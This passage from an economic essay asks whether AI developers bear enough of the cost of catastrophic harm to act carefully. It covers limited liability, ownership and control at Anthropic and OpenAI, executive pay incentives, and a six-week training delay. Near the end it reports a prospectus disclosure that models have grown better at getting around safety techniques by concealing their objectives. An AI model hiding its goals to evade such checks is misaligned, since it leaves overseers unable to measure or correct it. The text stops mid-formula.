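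A frontier developer can't easily use this method for training a model, which takes far more money than a small corporation has, but it could more easily use it for running one. The software firm in the hospital accident had capped its liability at $5 million, and a developer that wanted to distance itself from its riskiest customers could sell to them only through such firms.

American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, but a bankrupt subsidiary can't pay. Some federal appeals courts used to hold a parent company liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable only if it operated the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents in some parts of the country protection that parents elsewhere already had. Akey and Appel compared plants in those regions with plants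 elsewhere, using data on 6,953 parent companies and allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals.

Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than other plants, though they didn't produce more goods. They also did 15% to 17% less of one kind of pollution control, changes to equipment and production processes. The increase in waste was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. Share prices of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments, which suggests that investors understood the case's value to those companies.

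An increase of 5% to 9% is real but modest. Most of these plants' incentives to control pollution evidently came from elsewhere, such as regulators or the prospect that the subsidiary itself would have to pay. But these were often large, professionally managed corporations, and they responded to a fairly technical change in who would pay after a bankruptcy.

A later ruling, the 2008 Apex Oil decision, changed exposure in the opposite direction by making it harder for companies to shed certain cleanup duties in bankruptcy. This left their lenders with more to lose. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), affected companies then had to pay more to borrow, and they reduced their pollution. So lenders, as well as shareholders, can push a company to take more care. A developer that borrows heavily to build data centers might face some of this pressure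 if its lenders believe a disaster could happen before they are repaid.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies the liability of individual bankers, rather than companies, in New England between 1867 and 1880. When a bank failed, creditors could pursue its managers' personal wealth, which traditionally included whatever their wives had brought into the marriage. New laws put a wife's property out of reach, but only for couples who married after the change. The researchers could therefore compare bankers in the same region at the same time who differed mainly in their wedding dates. Banks run by men whose wives' property was protected borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to renew bad loans, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was relatively rich.

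This evidence is closer to Taleb's case than the studies of oil wells and pollution are, because the danger was a rare crash and the bankers had years of good results before it. But a banker in 1870 knew that banks fail, and polluters and drillers face harms that are common enough to learn from. Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, and a developer that doesn't believe in one may not respond to exposure in the same way.

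### A $20 billion test

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products. Trout started from the common view that frontier developers are judgment-proof, and tested it by asking what would happen to each company if a court ordered it to pay $20 billion. That figure is roughly the most insurance any single company can buy, not an estimate of the harm AI might cause.

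In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and was worth a trillion or more. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would clearly have failed. Anthropic, which had annual revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, would probably have failed unless its investors had put in more money. OpenAI's result was uncertain. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before, and most of its value lay in software and staff, which victims can't easily seize. Trout thought xAI was more likely to pass because it had a huge supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune was then about $374 billion.

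Anthropic's finances have changed greatly since then. Mowshowitz calculates that by October 2026 it had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its operations had generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. A $20 billion judgment would be more than five times that six-month cash flow, but less than a tenth of the $210 billion Anthropic had after its offering. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know less about its finances.

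For larger judgments, the table shows what share of its victims' losses Anthropic could pay. The last column shows the share it could pay if the company's entire value after its first day of trading, $1.75 trillion, could be turned into cash.

| Harm | Paid from $210 billion | Paid from $1.75 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $400 billion | 53% | 100% |
| $2 trillion | 11% | 88% |
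| $16 trillion | 1% | 11% |

The last row is the cost of a pandemic. Cutler and Summers, in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, roughly half in lost output and half in deaths and damaged health. Among other dangers, AI experts worry that a model could help a criminal make a biological weapon. A court might not hold the developer responsible for what the criminal did. If it did, even Alphabet or Microsoft could pay only a fraction of a loss that size, since their market values were in the low trillions when Trout looked at them.

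A precaution that reduced the chance of a pandemic on this scale from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $80 billion to society but only about $1 billion to a developer with $210 billion.

The table also overstates what victims would recover, because other creditors would have claims too. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October, and press reports at the time of the offering put them at $900 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $900 billion is more than 13 years of revenue, although revenue had grown by 45% in three months. The commitments differ from ordinary debts because Anthropic gets computing power in return and a supplier could sell unused capacity to someone else. But a bankrupt developer would break many of these contracts. If its suppliers had valid claims for $400 billion, its victims had claims for another $400 billion,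 and both groups ranked equally, the victims would get $105 billion, about a quarter of their losses. Lenders with collateral would be paid before either group.

Developers may be richer now than when Trout ran the test and still be judgment-proof against the disasters people worry about most. But passing the test shows that another $20 billion of insurance would add little to what the richest developers can already pay, which is close to what Trout wanted to know.

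### Racing and overconfidence

Trout was surprised to conclude that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem. Trout thinks that even if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run them, would not act very differently. Trout infers that other forces are stronger.

This thought experiment is less informative than it looks. In the example with $2 trillion of harm, adding $20 billion to the developer's assets would raise the value of the precaution to the developer from $0.75 billion to $0.85 billion. Adding $80 billion instead would raise it to $1.15 billion. The precaution costs $5 billion, so the developer would skip it either way. Someone who believed that lack of assets was the whole problem should therefore also expect Altman and Musk to carry on as before.

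Trout has better reasons for worrying about competition. Companies in a race clearly benefit from making their models more capable and fixing faults that annoy customers, but they gain little from preventing a disaster that may never happen. In 2025 Trout could cite reports that companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release, as well as OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The race has not eased since then. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

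Overconfidence has a similar effect. People who found start-ups tend to be optimists, and investors look for founders who will take big risks. Trout adds a selection effect like the one in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize is worth. The developer most willing to build a powerful system quickly may be the one that most underestimated the danger. Companies soon learn from common accidents, but they can't learn from a rare catastrophe until it happens.

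Evidence of neglect can't show which cause matters most, because a company with too few assets would also neglect catastrophes. Suppose the developer in the example has unlimited assets, so the precaution saves it the full $10 billion, but taking the precaution also delays its next model and hands $10 billion of profit to a rival. The precaution then costs the developer $15 billion in total, so the developer skips it. Society would lose only the other $5 billion, because the rival gains the profit that the developer gives up.

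Or suppose there is no race, but the developer thinks the chance of disaster is 0.01% when it is really 1%. The precaution then appears to save it $100 million, which is less than the $750 million it saves a developer that estimates the risk correctly but has only $150 billion. If the developer underestimates the risk and also has only $150 billion, the precaution appears to save it $7.5 million.

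For a harm of $20 billion, then, Trout is right about the richest companies. They could pay, so if they are careless, it must be for some other reason. For a harm of $2 trillion, any one of the three problems is enough to stop the precaution, even if the other two are solved. Liability can help with racing if it applies to every competitor, because a careful company then falls less far behind, but it does much less about overconfidence.

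### Future profits

The basic formula counts only what a company owns today, but if the company goes bankrupt, its owners also lose the profits they expected from it later. Trout takes this objection from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. It is a strong objection for AI developers, because their shareholders are mostly paying for future profits.

Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value is an estimate of everything its owners stand to lose, including those profits. Halving a 1% chance of losing it all is worth $8.75 billion to them, more than the $5 billion the precaution costs, so a developer run for its shareholders should take the precaution. This holds even though the company is judgment-proof, with nowhere near enough cash to pay $2 trillion in damages, because its owners have nearly as much to lose as the victims.

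This reply to Shavell has limits. For the $16 trillion pandemic, the precaution is still worth only $8.75 billion to the owners but $80 billion to society. The reply also assumes that the people in charge want what shareholders want, but whether they do depends on their own pay and shareholdings.

More importantly, owners can lose their future profits without an accident. Evans and Gilpatric's model distinguishes companies that are most likely to fail because of an accident from those that are most likely to fail because they earn too little. The first kind may take more care than is efficient. The second kind takes less care than the simple judgment-proof formula predicts, because spending money on safety makes them more likely to fail financially. Trout thinks AI start-ups are the second kind, since falling behind is a more immediate danger to them than a catastrophe.

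A small increase in the odds of losing the race is enough to reverse the decision. The precaution leaves the owners $3.75 billion better off after its cost, but that gain disappears if it also raises the chance that the company falls behind and becomes worthless by just over 0.2 percentage points. If it raises the chance by a full point, the owners lose $17.5 billion on average, twice what the precaution saves them before its cost. When owners expect the company to be worth more in the future, they have more to lose from a catastrophe, but also more to lose from falling behind.

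Anthropic's finances in late 2026 fit neither kind neatly. It is profitable and has a great deal of cash, so it is less likely to run out of money than the start-ups Trout described. But it has promised to pay suppliers far more than it has, and it can do so only if it keeps growing.

### The hope of rescue

Owners have less to fear from a disaster if they expect the government to rescue them. Economists sometimes call the resulting carelessness charity hazard. In the example, the precaution is worth $8.75 billion to owners who would lose everything in a disaster. If they think there is a 50% chance that the government would rescue them in full, the precaution is worth about $4.4 billion to them, which is less than it costs. It is worth less than it costs whenever they put the chance of a full rescue above about 43%.

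Trout names two conditions for such a rescue. The disaster must be large enough to force the government to act, and the government must regard the industry as too important to let fail. An AI catastrophe would clearly meet the first condition. The second looked increasingly likely to be met in 2025, when Trout found that administrations of both parties saw AI as critical to national security and the economy.

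The owners' incentives depend on who gets rescued. A government could keep a developer's models running because hospitals and the military depend on them, while letting its shareholders lose their whole investment. The owners would then have as much to fear as before. Help can also take less obvious forms than a bailout, such as cheap loans, generous government contracts, or emergency services that the developer isn't billed for.

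The *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 suggests that a company clearly at fault shouldn't expect much government help. Trout, who looked at the case briefly, found that the government provided emergency services and money but seems to have recovered most of its costs. But an oil company is easier to replace than the maker of a model that half the economy uses.

A disaster could also turn the public and the government against the whole industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies faced a regulatory backlash that hurt their profits and slowed construction of new plants. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout points out that a backlash and a bailout are to some extent alternatives, so a developer that fears a backlash should count less on a bailout.

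A backlash adds to what a careless developer can lose, but much of the damage falls on its competitors. If a disaster destroyed $4 trillion of value across the industry and the developer responsible had owned a quarter of that value, it would lose $1 trillion and its rivals would lose $3 trillion. American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants because they understood that each of them depended on the others' care, but they did so only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

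## What founders, employees and investors gain and lose

The people who run a company can lose much more or much less than the company does. If a disaster destroyed all of Anthropic's market value, each of its founders would lose more than $20 billion, while an executive who had sold every share a month earlier would lose only their job. Liability makes a company safer only if it changes these people's decisions, so its effect depends partly on what they own and when they can sell it.

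### How shares and options reward risk

A share's value can rise without limit, but limited liability keeps it from falling below zero. This matters most when a plan could do more harm than the company can pay for.

An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, and technology companies often pay their staff partly in options. Someone with an option to buy at $83 gains $57 if the share reaches $140, and nothing if it ends at $80, $10 or zero, so the option gives them no reason to care how far below $83 the price falls.

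Suppose a developer has to choose between a steady plan, which will make each share worth $100, and a fast plan, which will make each share worth $140 unless there is a disaster. A disaster would make the shares worthless and leave outsiders with uncompensated losses of $200 per share. For a company with about 17 billion shares, like Anthropic, those losses would total $3.4 trillion. The choice depends on q, the chance of disaster, and on who makes it.

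| Who chooses | Prefers the fast plan if | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who also counts outsiders' losses | 140 × (1 − q) − 200 × q > 100 | 12% |
| Shareholder | 140 × (1 − q) > 100 | 29% |
| Holder of an option to buy at $83 | 57 × (1 − q) > 17 | 70% |
| Shareholder who sells before any disaster, to buyers who don't suspect the danger | 140 > 100 | No limit |

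How much an option holder has to lose depends heavily on the option's fixed price. An early employee who can buy shares at $1 has nearly as much to lose as a shareholder, and would also stop at about 29%. The recklessness comes from options with a fixed price close to the share's current value.

The last row depends on what the buyers know. If they knew the chance of disaster, they would pay less, and the seller's limit would fall back to 29%. It wouldn't fall to 12%, because the buyers wouldn't have to pay for the outsiders' losses either. A leader who has sold everything also has no financial reason to prevent a later disaster, even if the sale was honest.

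### Who owns and who controls the developers

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, according to Lichtenberg's calculation from the company's filing (*Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each stake is worth about $20 billion. Options make up less than 1% of these holdings, so the founders' incentives are those of shareholders.

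The founders' power doesn't depend on how much stock they own. A company that the seven founders own together holds a special share, which gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder can stay in that company by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the time of the public offering. A founder could therefore part with nearly $20 billion of stock, keep $400 million, and have as much say as before. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes two limits on this power. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The special share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

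The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, had four trustees and one empty seat in October. The trustees included the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They have no money at stake, so by Taleb's standard they have little skin in the game, but they also can't profit from developing AI faster. Judges likewise have no financial stake in their cases, and few people would trust them more if they did.

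The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has the power to appoint OpenAI's board and also owns a large stake in the company. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Nearly everything it hopes to do for the world depends on OpenAI's value, so its directors have some of a shareholder's reasons to favor growth, even though they can't keep the money.

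OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still had no equity in the company in October 2026. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman explained this to Vanity Fair and said that if putting the company's mission first made the share price drop, "then it falls". Altman does have extensive investments elsewhere, which *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) treats as a possible source of conflicts of interest. If OpenAI did business with a company that Altman partly owned, he could profit from OpenAI's growth without owning any OpenAI equity.

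| Holder | Claim on profits | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's seven founders | About 10% together | 50.1% of votes on most matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of Anthropic's board |
| Amazon | Roughly 15% to 19% of Anthropic (June estimate) | Mainly shares without votes |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic (June) | Mainly shares without votes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Appoints OpenAI's board |
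| Microsoft | 27% of OpenAI | Doesn't appoint the board |
| Sam Altman | None in OpenAI | Runs OpenAI as chief executive |

Altman's case shows how owning shares differs from having skin in the game. A shareholder is exposed to the company's losses, which may be small compared with the harm to others, and also shares in its gains. Altman has no shares in OpenAI, so he has less to lose from a disaster there and less to gain from risking one.

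### Founders and employees

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* that each of Anthropic's founders sold about $280 million of shares in the public offering, or 1.4% of what each owned. Under agreements signed before the listing, they may sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results.

These sales could matter more than their size suggests, because people are usually more cautious with their own fortunes than the table assumes. Suppose a founder values every doubling of personal wealth equally, so that going from $1 billion to $2 billion is worth as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. If this founder's only wealth is 240 million shares and $280 million in cash, they would choose the fast plan only if the chance of disaster was below 7%, a stricter limit than the 12% that would be best for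 everyone. After selling 29% of the shares at $83, they would have about $6 billion that a disaster at Anthropic could not affect, and would accept a chance of disaster of up to 16%.

The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, though Sataua notes that Anthropic's filing calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. If the founders keep them, as they may well do, they have a reason to take more risk. Extra personal wealth adds little to the life of someone already rich, but a second billion dollars for malaria nets may save almost as many lives as the first. Founders who see their shares mainly as future donations might therefore accept risks close to the ordinary shareholder's limit of 29%. But people who want to save strangers' lives presumably don't want their company to kill any, and if they count those losses fully, their limit is 12%.

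Employees also have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each. Even if that total includes the founders, the average for everyone else is well over $10 million.

Owning shares probably doesn't make an individual engineer much more careful. Suppose an engineer with $20 million of shares could reduce the chance of the company's collapse by one in ten thousand by spending an extra month on tests. That reduction would be worth $2,000 to the engineer and $175 million to the company's owners as a group. The engineer might do the tests out of professional pride or fear of blame, but is unlikely to do them for the $2,000. Shares give an employee a much stronger reason to object to a decision that could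 halve the company's value, if the employee hears about it in time and thinks objecting will help.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Many of them presumably owned shares whose value depended on rapid progress. Their signatures are some evidence that wealth hasn't kept them from seeing the danger. But they risked little by signing, and they asked for tools that would apply to the whole industry, so their own employers wouldn't fall behind. They said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

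### Investors and cloud partners

Someone with $100,000 in a retirement fund might have $2,000 of it in Anthropic. If Anthropic collapsed on its own, this investor would lose only that $2,000. But if an AI disaster destroyed Anthropic and also took 20% off the value of everything else in the fund, the investor would lose $21,600, nearly all of it on other holdings. Diversified investors therefore bear some of the harm a developer does to outsiders. They also tend to own shares in several competing developers, so they gain little when one beats another and would lose little if all of them slowed down together.

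These shareholders would be good people to put in charge, at least for preventing disasters that damage other businesses. A disaster that mostly killed retired people might hardly affect share prices. But public shareholders have almost no power at Anthropic. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Investors have become used to this. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, and such companies have tended to do better than comparable stocks in their first three years.

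Amazon and Google each own much more of Anthropic than any founder does. Fortune (2026) estimated in June that Amazon owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of the company, worth perhaps $135 billion to $160 billion at the time, and that Google owned roughly 14%. Both also rent out the computers that AI developers need. In *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing.

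A company that is owed years of rent is much like a lender. The rent it is owed doesn't rise if the tenant does very well, and the payments stop if the tenant collapses. If the rent were its only interest, it would prefer a steady plan to a risky one, however small the chance of disaster. So a cloud company's leases to an AI developer encourage caution, while its shares in the developer encourage risk. Outsiders will find it hard to judge which incentive is stronger, because a developer in a hurry also rents more computers.

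Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. Because it has a stake in Anthropic, it keeps part of the profit when Anthropic beats it, which slightly weakens its reasons to race. A cloud company may also be sued if a model it hosts causes an accident. A supplier can write safety conditions into its contracts, and a developer can't easily do without a supplier of this size, though none of this gives the supplier control.

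### How much of the gain developers keep

The founders' billions may be small compared with what AI is worth to everyone else, although they seem to confirm the premise that the people who make the decisions keep a large part of the gains.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured roughly 7% at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth every year as competitors caught up. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products, so gains can be externalities, just as losses can.

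This changes the argument, because a developer's choice depends on the two shares together. If it keeps a share g of the benefits and bears a share h of the harm, it will go ahead when

g × benefits > h × harm

Society should want a developer to go ahead when the benefits are larger than the harm. The developer is reckless if its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm, and too timid if it is smaller. A developer that kept 2% of the benefits and bore 2% of the harm would make the right decision every time.

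Suppose Nordhaus's 2.2% applies to Anthropic. In a disaster that did $2 trillion of harm, its owners could lose their whole $1.75 trillion, equal to 88% of the harm. In a $16 trillion pandemic, the same loss would equal 11%. Both shares are far above 2.2%, so by this reckoning Anthropic's owners have too little reason to take risks unless the disaster would cost more than about $80 trillion. Someone who accepted this calculation would want to subsidize AI developers and would worry about recklessness only where it could lead to the very worst outcomes.

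Nordhaus's figure of 2.2% is an average over half a century of innovations in most of the American economy, and AI companies may keep a larger or smaller share of the value they create. More importantly, an average can be misleading about a particular decision in a race. For example, an AI model might be worth $100 billion a year to its users. Its developer can release it now or spend three more months testing it, by which time a rival will have an equally good one. Whoever releases first will keep the market for ten years and earn 2.2% of the model's value over that time, or $22 billion. If the developer releases now, users get the model three months sooner, which is worth $25 billion to them. The developer's $22 billion is 88% of that benefit, although it is only 2.2% of the model's value over the ten years. Most of the $22 billion comes from taking the market from the rival, which doesn't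 benefit society.

Nordhaus's estimate is also more relevant to whether a company does the work at all than to how carefully it does it. When the developer in the earlier examples considers a $5 billion precaution, it would pay the full $5 billion, and its customers' gains from AI don't affect the calculation. Those gains do matter when the precaution is a long delay, because customers have to wait for them.

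The people who gain may not be the ones harmed. Cheaper software for a bank doesn't compensate the family of a patient who died because a hospital lost its records. Taleb and Sandis's objection about consent is just as strong when the developer gives away most of the benefits.

So the first premise is probably false if it means that developers keep much of the total value of AI. But the argument depends only on the decision-makers' share of the gain being larger than their share of the harm in the decision being made. This is most likely when rivals are close behind and the possible harm is enormous.

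### Bank chiefs in the crisis of 2008

The financial crisis is a good test of whether owning a lot of stock makes leaders careful about rare disasters. Banks had taken large risks that paid well for years, and many of their chief executives held most of their wealth in their own bank's shares.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, compares what the chief executives of nearly a hundred large American banks owned and earned in 2006 with how their banks did once the crisis began. The banks whose chiefs had the most to lose did no better than the others, and on some measures did worse, though they should have done better if owning stock makes leaders careful. Banks that paid their chiefs more in options and cash bonuses did no worse than the others, so the study also doesn't support the popular view that bonuses caused the crisis.

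Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that bank chief executives sold shares ahead of the 2008 crisis, and the executives lost about $30 million each on average. This suggests that they didn't foresee the crisis, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knowingly gambled with other people's money.

Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann gave a different account in *The Wages of Failure* (2010). They added up what the top five executives at each of two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had received from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000. The total was about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman. These sums were well above the value of the executives' shares in 2000, so the executives came out ahead over the whole period even though their remaining shares became almost worthless.

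The two studies don't contradict each other. An executive might start with $100 million of shares, take out $200 million over several good years, and then lose another $900 million on paper in a crash. Fahlenbrach and Stulz would record a terrible loss, and Bebchuk and colleagues would record a profit of $100 million. The second way of counting is a better measure of the temptation to take risks, because the $200 million was safe whatever happened next, unless someone could take it back (clawback). It doesn't prove that the executives gave in to it. Bebchuk and colleagues concluded only that nobody could rule out pay as a cause, and executives who expected a collapse would surely have sold the rest of their shares too.

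Another explanation is that they were overconfident. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for chief executives who thought too highly of their own companies. One sign they used was whether an executive kept company options long after it would have been sensible to cash them in. Chief executives' jobs and reputations already depend on the company, so a prudent executive would usually cash the options in and invest the money elsewhere. The executives they classed as overconfident had 65% higher odds of buying another company. When these executives announced a purchase, their company's share price fell by 0.9% on average, compared with 0.12% for other executives.

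A leader who refuses to sell shares may be committed to doing the job carefully or may be unable to imagine that it will go wrong, and outsiders can't tell which. This is a problem for Taleb's advice to watch how much people put at risk. Anthropic's founders kept nearly 99% of their shares in the offering, but this is weak evidence of either quality because they had agreed to restrictions on selling.

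The New England bankers of the 1870s, by contrast, did run safer banks when they had more to lose. This may be because they were liable for the bank's debts and could lose far more than they had invested, while the bank chiefs of 2008 could lose only their investment. The chiefs' stock gave them the same interests as their shareholders, who were also protected by limited liability and had mostly been happy with the risks. In the example of the steady and fast plans, more stock moves a leader toward the shareholder's limit of 29%. To get to 12%, the leader has to bear some of what outsiders lose.

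The comparison is loose because the two groups of bankers worked more than a century apart, under different regulators. But it suggests that giving AI executives more shares would be a poor way to protect the public. Overconfidence is also a problem for other ways of increasing executives' personal exposure, since the bank chiefs of 2008 had fortunes at stake and still didn't see the danger.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

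On November 30, 2026, eleven days after listing its shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was a test of whether a developer will give up money for caution. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, would begin in January instead of November. Although no accident had forced the delay, the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

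Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The cost of waiting is hard to estimate because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models. If the new model would raise revenue by 45%, the same as revenue growth in the third quarter, a six-week delay would postpone about $3.5 billion of sales. The lost profit would be smaller, but the delay could cost much more if customers switched permanently to a rival.

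Shareholders don't seem to have minded the delay. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. This added about $1.8 billion to the value of each founder's holding. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, valued a lower risk of disaster, or reacted to something else, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which. In this case, at least, caution didn't lead to the immediate fall in share price that a developer might fear.

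Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training in those weeks anyway. A second commenter replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work, which is a sacrifice whatever the training schedule. The second commenter also thought that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much because of its own safety problems, in which case Anthropic may have hardly fallen behind.

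The six-week delay would probably have a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, which found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks. But slowing progress was only part of the purpose. If Anthropic used the time to make its model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

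The delay shows that a listed company can put off an important project for safety, which some people would have doubted. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's filing as saying that it would not slow down on its own. The delay is weaker evidence that financial exposure produces caution, because the founders control most of the votes and shareholders who disliked the decision could only have sold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains the decision by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. By Altman's account, OpenAI also put safety ahead of money when it decided not to list in 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that he thought safety concerns made it the wrong time. Because Altman had no shares to sell, he gave up less by waiting than most chief executives would have.

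On the same day, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop the next one. This promise gives a better idea of how much the company will do on its own. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every company. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126.

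## Whether sharing in extinction makes developers careful

If AI killed everyone, the founders of Anthropic would lose their lives as well as their shares, and their families and friends would die too. Taleb and Sandis wanted helicopter mechanics to fly in the machines they repair, and people who build dangerous AI already meet that standard. Someone who accepts the earlier sections about limited liability could still argue that limited liability doesn't matter for the risk of extinction, because fear of death will make developers careful where fear of paying damages can't.

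*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the closest precedent. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, including their own. Three of them investigated and concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report ended by calling for further work. The danger had led the scientists to check, but the project carried out the test before they were certain it was safe. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it couldn't have.

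### What insiders said in 2026

Fear of extinction can only restrain people who think extinction is possible, and many AI developers do. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, rather than fake.

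Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what developers believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, which would mean that the people with the most power to act on the risk fear it most.

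Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, or to encourage regulation that would protect them from competitors. That suspicion doesn't explain Coxon's resignation very well, since someone promoting Anthropic would be unlikely to accuse it of irresponsibility.

Anthropic's prospectus, which warned of existential risks to humanity, came out the following month. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledged this concern within its own organization. The company also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. As a result, it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a company thinks a disaster is, because companies list remote dangers to protect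 themselves from lawsuits.

Nolan writes that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, quote Amodei as speaking of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include disasters that leave many people alive, so his estimate for extinction may be lower.

Most of the developers who think AI might kill them are still building it. Some may be afraid but stay because they believe their own work makes the disaster less likely. Anthropic's six-week delay also suggests that the fear has some effect. But most people wouldn't board a plane with a 10% risk of death, so these developers must have reasons for accepting such a risk that airline passengers don't have.

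### Equal losses and unequal gains

Suppose an executive would accept up to a 5% risk of death in return for the rewards of success. Everyone else would get better medicine and cheaper services, but would accept at most a 1% risk. If the executive's AI system has a 3% risk of killing everybody, the executive will go ahead when everyone else would have refused, despite standing to lose as much as each of them.

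A person who weighs the gamble in this way accepts it when

(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

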